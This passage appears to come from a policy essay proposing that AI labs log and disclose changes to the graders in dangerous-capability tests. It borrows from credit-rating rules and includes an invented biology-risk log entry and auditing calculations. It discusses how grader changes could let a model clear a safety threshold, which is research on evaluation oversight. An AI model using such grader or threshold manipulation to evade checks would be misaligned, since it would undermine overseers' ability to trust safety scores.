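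The EBA's draft would also require a bank to give notice before making its checks on a model more lenient, but would let it report stricter checks afterwards. A rule for labs would need more careful wording, because on a test of dangerous abilities a stricter grader passes fewer answers and makes the model look safer. The disclosure deadline should therefore depend on whether a change makes release easier, not on whether the grader is stricter.

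Labs should also check their past decisions, as rating agencies in the EU must. If a new grader gives higher danger scores, a model already in use may now score above the threshold. Agencies get six months to review their ratings, but a lab that has stored its models' answers could re-score them in days.

### Who receives which details

The public would receive the date of a change, the reason for it and its effect on scores. A regulator or auditor would also receive the grader and the answers it scored. If the reason reveals a weakness, the lab could delay publishing that reason until it has fixed the weakness.

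Confidential reports can be wrong for a long time without the public noticing. In July 2026 ESMA fined Moody's German subsidiary €2,145,000 for sending it incorrect data (ESMA, 2026). Investment Executive's *Moody's Germany fined by regulators* reports that the errors included missing ratings and rating actions. The company's published ratings were unaffected, according to ESMA's *Public Notice Moody's Deutschland GmbH* (2026), so investors who used only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem. If a lab gave the public and confidential versions of each entry the same number, an auditor could easily find an entry that was missing from either one.

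### Who checks that the log is complete

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines the agencies every year. It must publish a summary of what it finds, how the agencies respond to serious problems, and whether they have followed its earlier recommendations (SEC staff, 2025). Readers can therefore see whether a problem has continued from one year to the next.

The results are mixed. In 2013, examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods. The American rule on publishing changes took effect in June 2015, but ThinkAdvisor (2018) reports that in 2018 examiners found a larger agency had issued a rating without applying any published method. Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024) counts 29 findings in that year's report. Eight concerned disclosure or reporting, and five of the 29 were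 serious enough to be called material deficiencies. Agencies still break the rules after years of annual inspections, but these figures can't show whether the rules made them more careful, since examiners may also have become better at finding problems.

Next Finance's *ESMA fines Moody's EUR1.24 million* describes a similar case in Europe, in which Moody's issued 19 ratings between 2011 and 2013 using a method it had never separately published.

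In the US, the form that accompanies each credit rating must state which version of its method the agency used, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. A similar requirement would be especially useful for AI. If labs printed a grader version beside every test score, a reader who saw version 4 in one system card and version 5 in the next would know to look for a log entry. Labs could also publish a digital fingerprint of each grader, a short code computed from its files. Any edit would change the code, but readers couldn't use it to reconstruct the grader.

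An auditor would still need to check whether the lab had wrongly classified changes as immaterial. Suppose the lab classified 200 changes as immaterial in a year, and ten of them were actually material. If the auditor examined 30 of the 200 at random, it would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the lab's complete version history, because a sample from the published log would miss any change the lab had left out.

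### A filled-in log entry

In the earlier invented example, a score of 50 or more calls for extra safeguards. The lab might record its new grader as follows.

| Line | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Grader 4 replaced by grader 5 on 3 May. Planned release on 1 June | Public |
| Reason | Grader 4 passed procedures that would fail in a laboratory | Public |
| What staff knew | They had already seen the new model's score with grader 4 | Public |
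| Previous model | 47 with grader 4, 39 with grader 5 | Public |
| New model | 56 with grader 4, 48 with grader 5 | Public |
| Disagreements on the new model | Grader 5 failed 11 answers that grader 4 passed, and passed 3 that it failed | Public |
| Expert review | Biologists read the 14 disputed answers and found that grader 5 had wrongly failed two. Corrected score: 50 | Public |
| Effect on the decision | Grader 5 alone would have cleared the model. With the corrected score, it needs extra safeguards | Public |
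| Approval | Head of testing on 3 May, safety committee on 20 May | Job titles public, names confidential |
| Evidence | Both grader prompts, the 14 answers and the biologists' notes | Regulator and auditor only |

Readers can tell from the line about what staff knew whether the lab could have chosen the grader because of its result. Here it could have, so the biologists' review matters more. An auditor could read the 14 answers and decide whether the biologists were right.

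The review also shows why the lab shouldn't simply accept the stricter grader. Grader 5 was more accurate overall, but its two mistakes were enough to put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Chance alone could still have moved the score by several points. The public can see how close the result was and judge the lab's caution with that in mind.

### An emergency fix and an accidental change

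Suppose that on 28 May, four days before the release, staff discover why grader 5 failed the two good answers. It had read only the first 3,000 words of each. They fix it that afternoon, too late to give the auditor two weeks' notice. The lab adds a second entry:

> "In an emergency change on 28 May, we replaced grader 5 with grader 5.1 because grader 5 ignored the end of long answers. The new model's score rose from 48 to 50, and the previous model's rose from 39 to 40. The change did not affect the decision, which already used the corrected score."

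The rule could let a lab make an emergency fix at once and tell the auditor within three days. But the lab should still have to publish both the old and new scores before it releases the model. Re-scoring the stored answers would take only hours, and without this condition a lab could call any late change an emergency to avoid publishing the scores. The auditor could also report how many emergencies each lab declared in a year.

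An accidental change needs a different kind of entry, because nobody decided to make it. Suppose that on 12 August the lab finds that a smaller model, released in July without extra safeguards, took the test under the wrong settings. Staff had copied an old file that allowed one attempt at each task instead of five. The model had scored 41. The lab would write:

> "On 12 August we found that one model had been given too few attempts at each task since 20 June. Its score of 41 is probably too low. We are repeating the test and reviewing the release decision."

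ESMA's guidance covers a similar error, the use of the wrong version of a model. Rating agencies must report any error that makes them review a rating, even if the rating stays the same. They must report it as soon as they can explain its impact, without waiting for the new rating. Under a similar rule, the AI lab would report the problem in August and add the correct score later. If the repeated test gave 46, the model would still be below the threshold, but by four points instead of nine.

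Errors in training are harder to correct, since the lab would have to retrain the model to find out exactly how they affected it. The entry could instead give the share of training affected and the checks the lab has made, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found that graders had seen chains of thought. The lab should also keep such entries online. The rating agency CI Ratings (2026) promises to keep error notices on its website for at least 12 months, but an AI model's outputs can pass on unwanted behavior long after that.

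### What it costs to run both graders

Automated graders make the comparison cheap. The lab in the example would need at most 200 extra gradings, one for each answer from the two models, which would cost up to $100 at 50 cents each. The biologists' review would add seven hours if they spent half an hour on each of the 14 disputed answers. If they read only those answers, they would miss any mistakes that both graders made, so they should also read a few answers on which the graders agreed.

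If people do all the grading, the same 200 extra gradings would take 100 hours. The lab could save time by having them grade only 30 of each model's 100 answers both ways. But with the amount of disagreement in this example, the estimate of the eight-point gap would have a standard error of about six points, which is too imprecise for a model near the threshold. A rough estimate would be enough for a model that scored 15, because no plausible error would bring its score close to 50. A rule could therefore require the full comparison only when a score is close enough to the threshold for the change to matter.

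Keeping old answers so that they can be re-scored also creates a risk, because a collection of working procedures for making a pathogen would be valuable to a thief. A lab could store the answers on isolated computers and delete them once it no longer needs them to compare models. Sometimes the lab won't be able to run the old grader, for instance because it has deleted a model the grader depended on. The entry should then state that no comparison is possible, so that readers don't treat the old and new scores as a trend.
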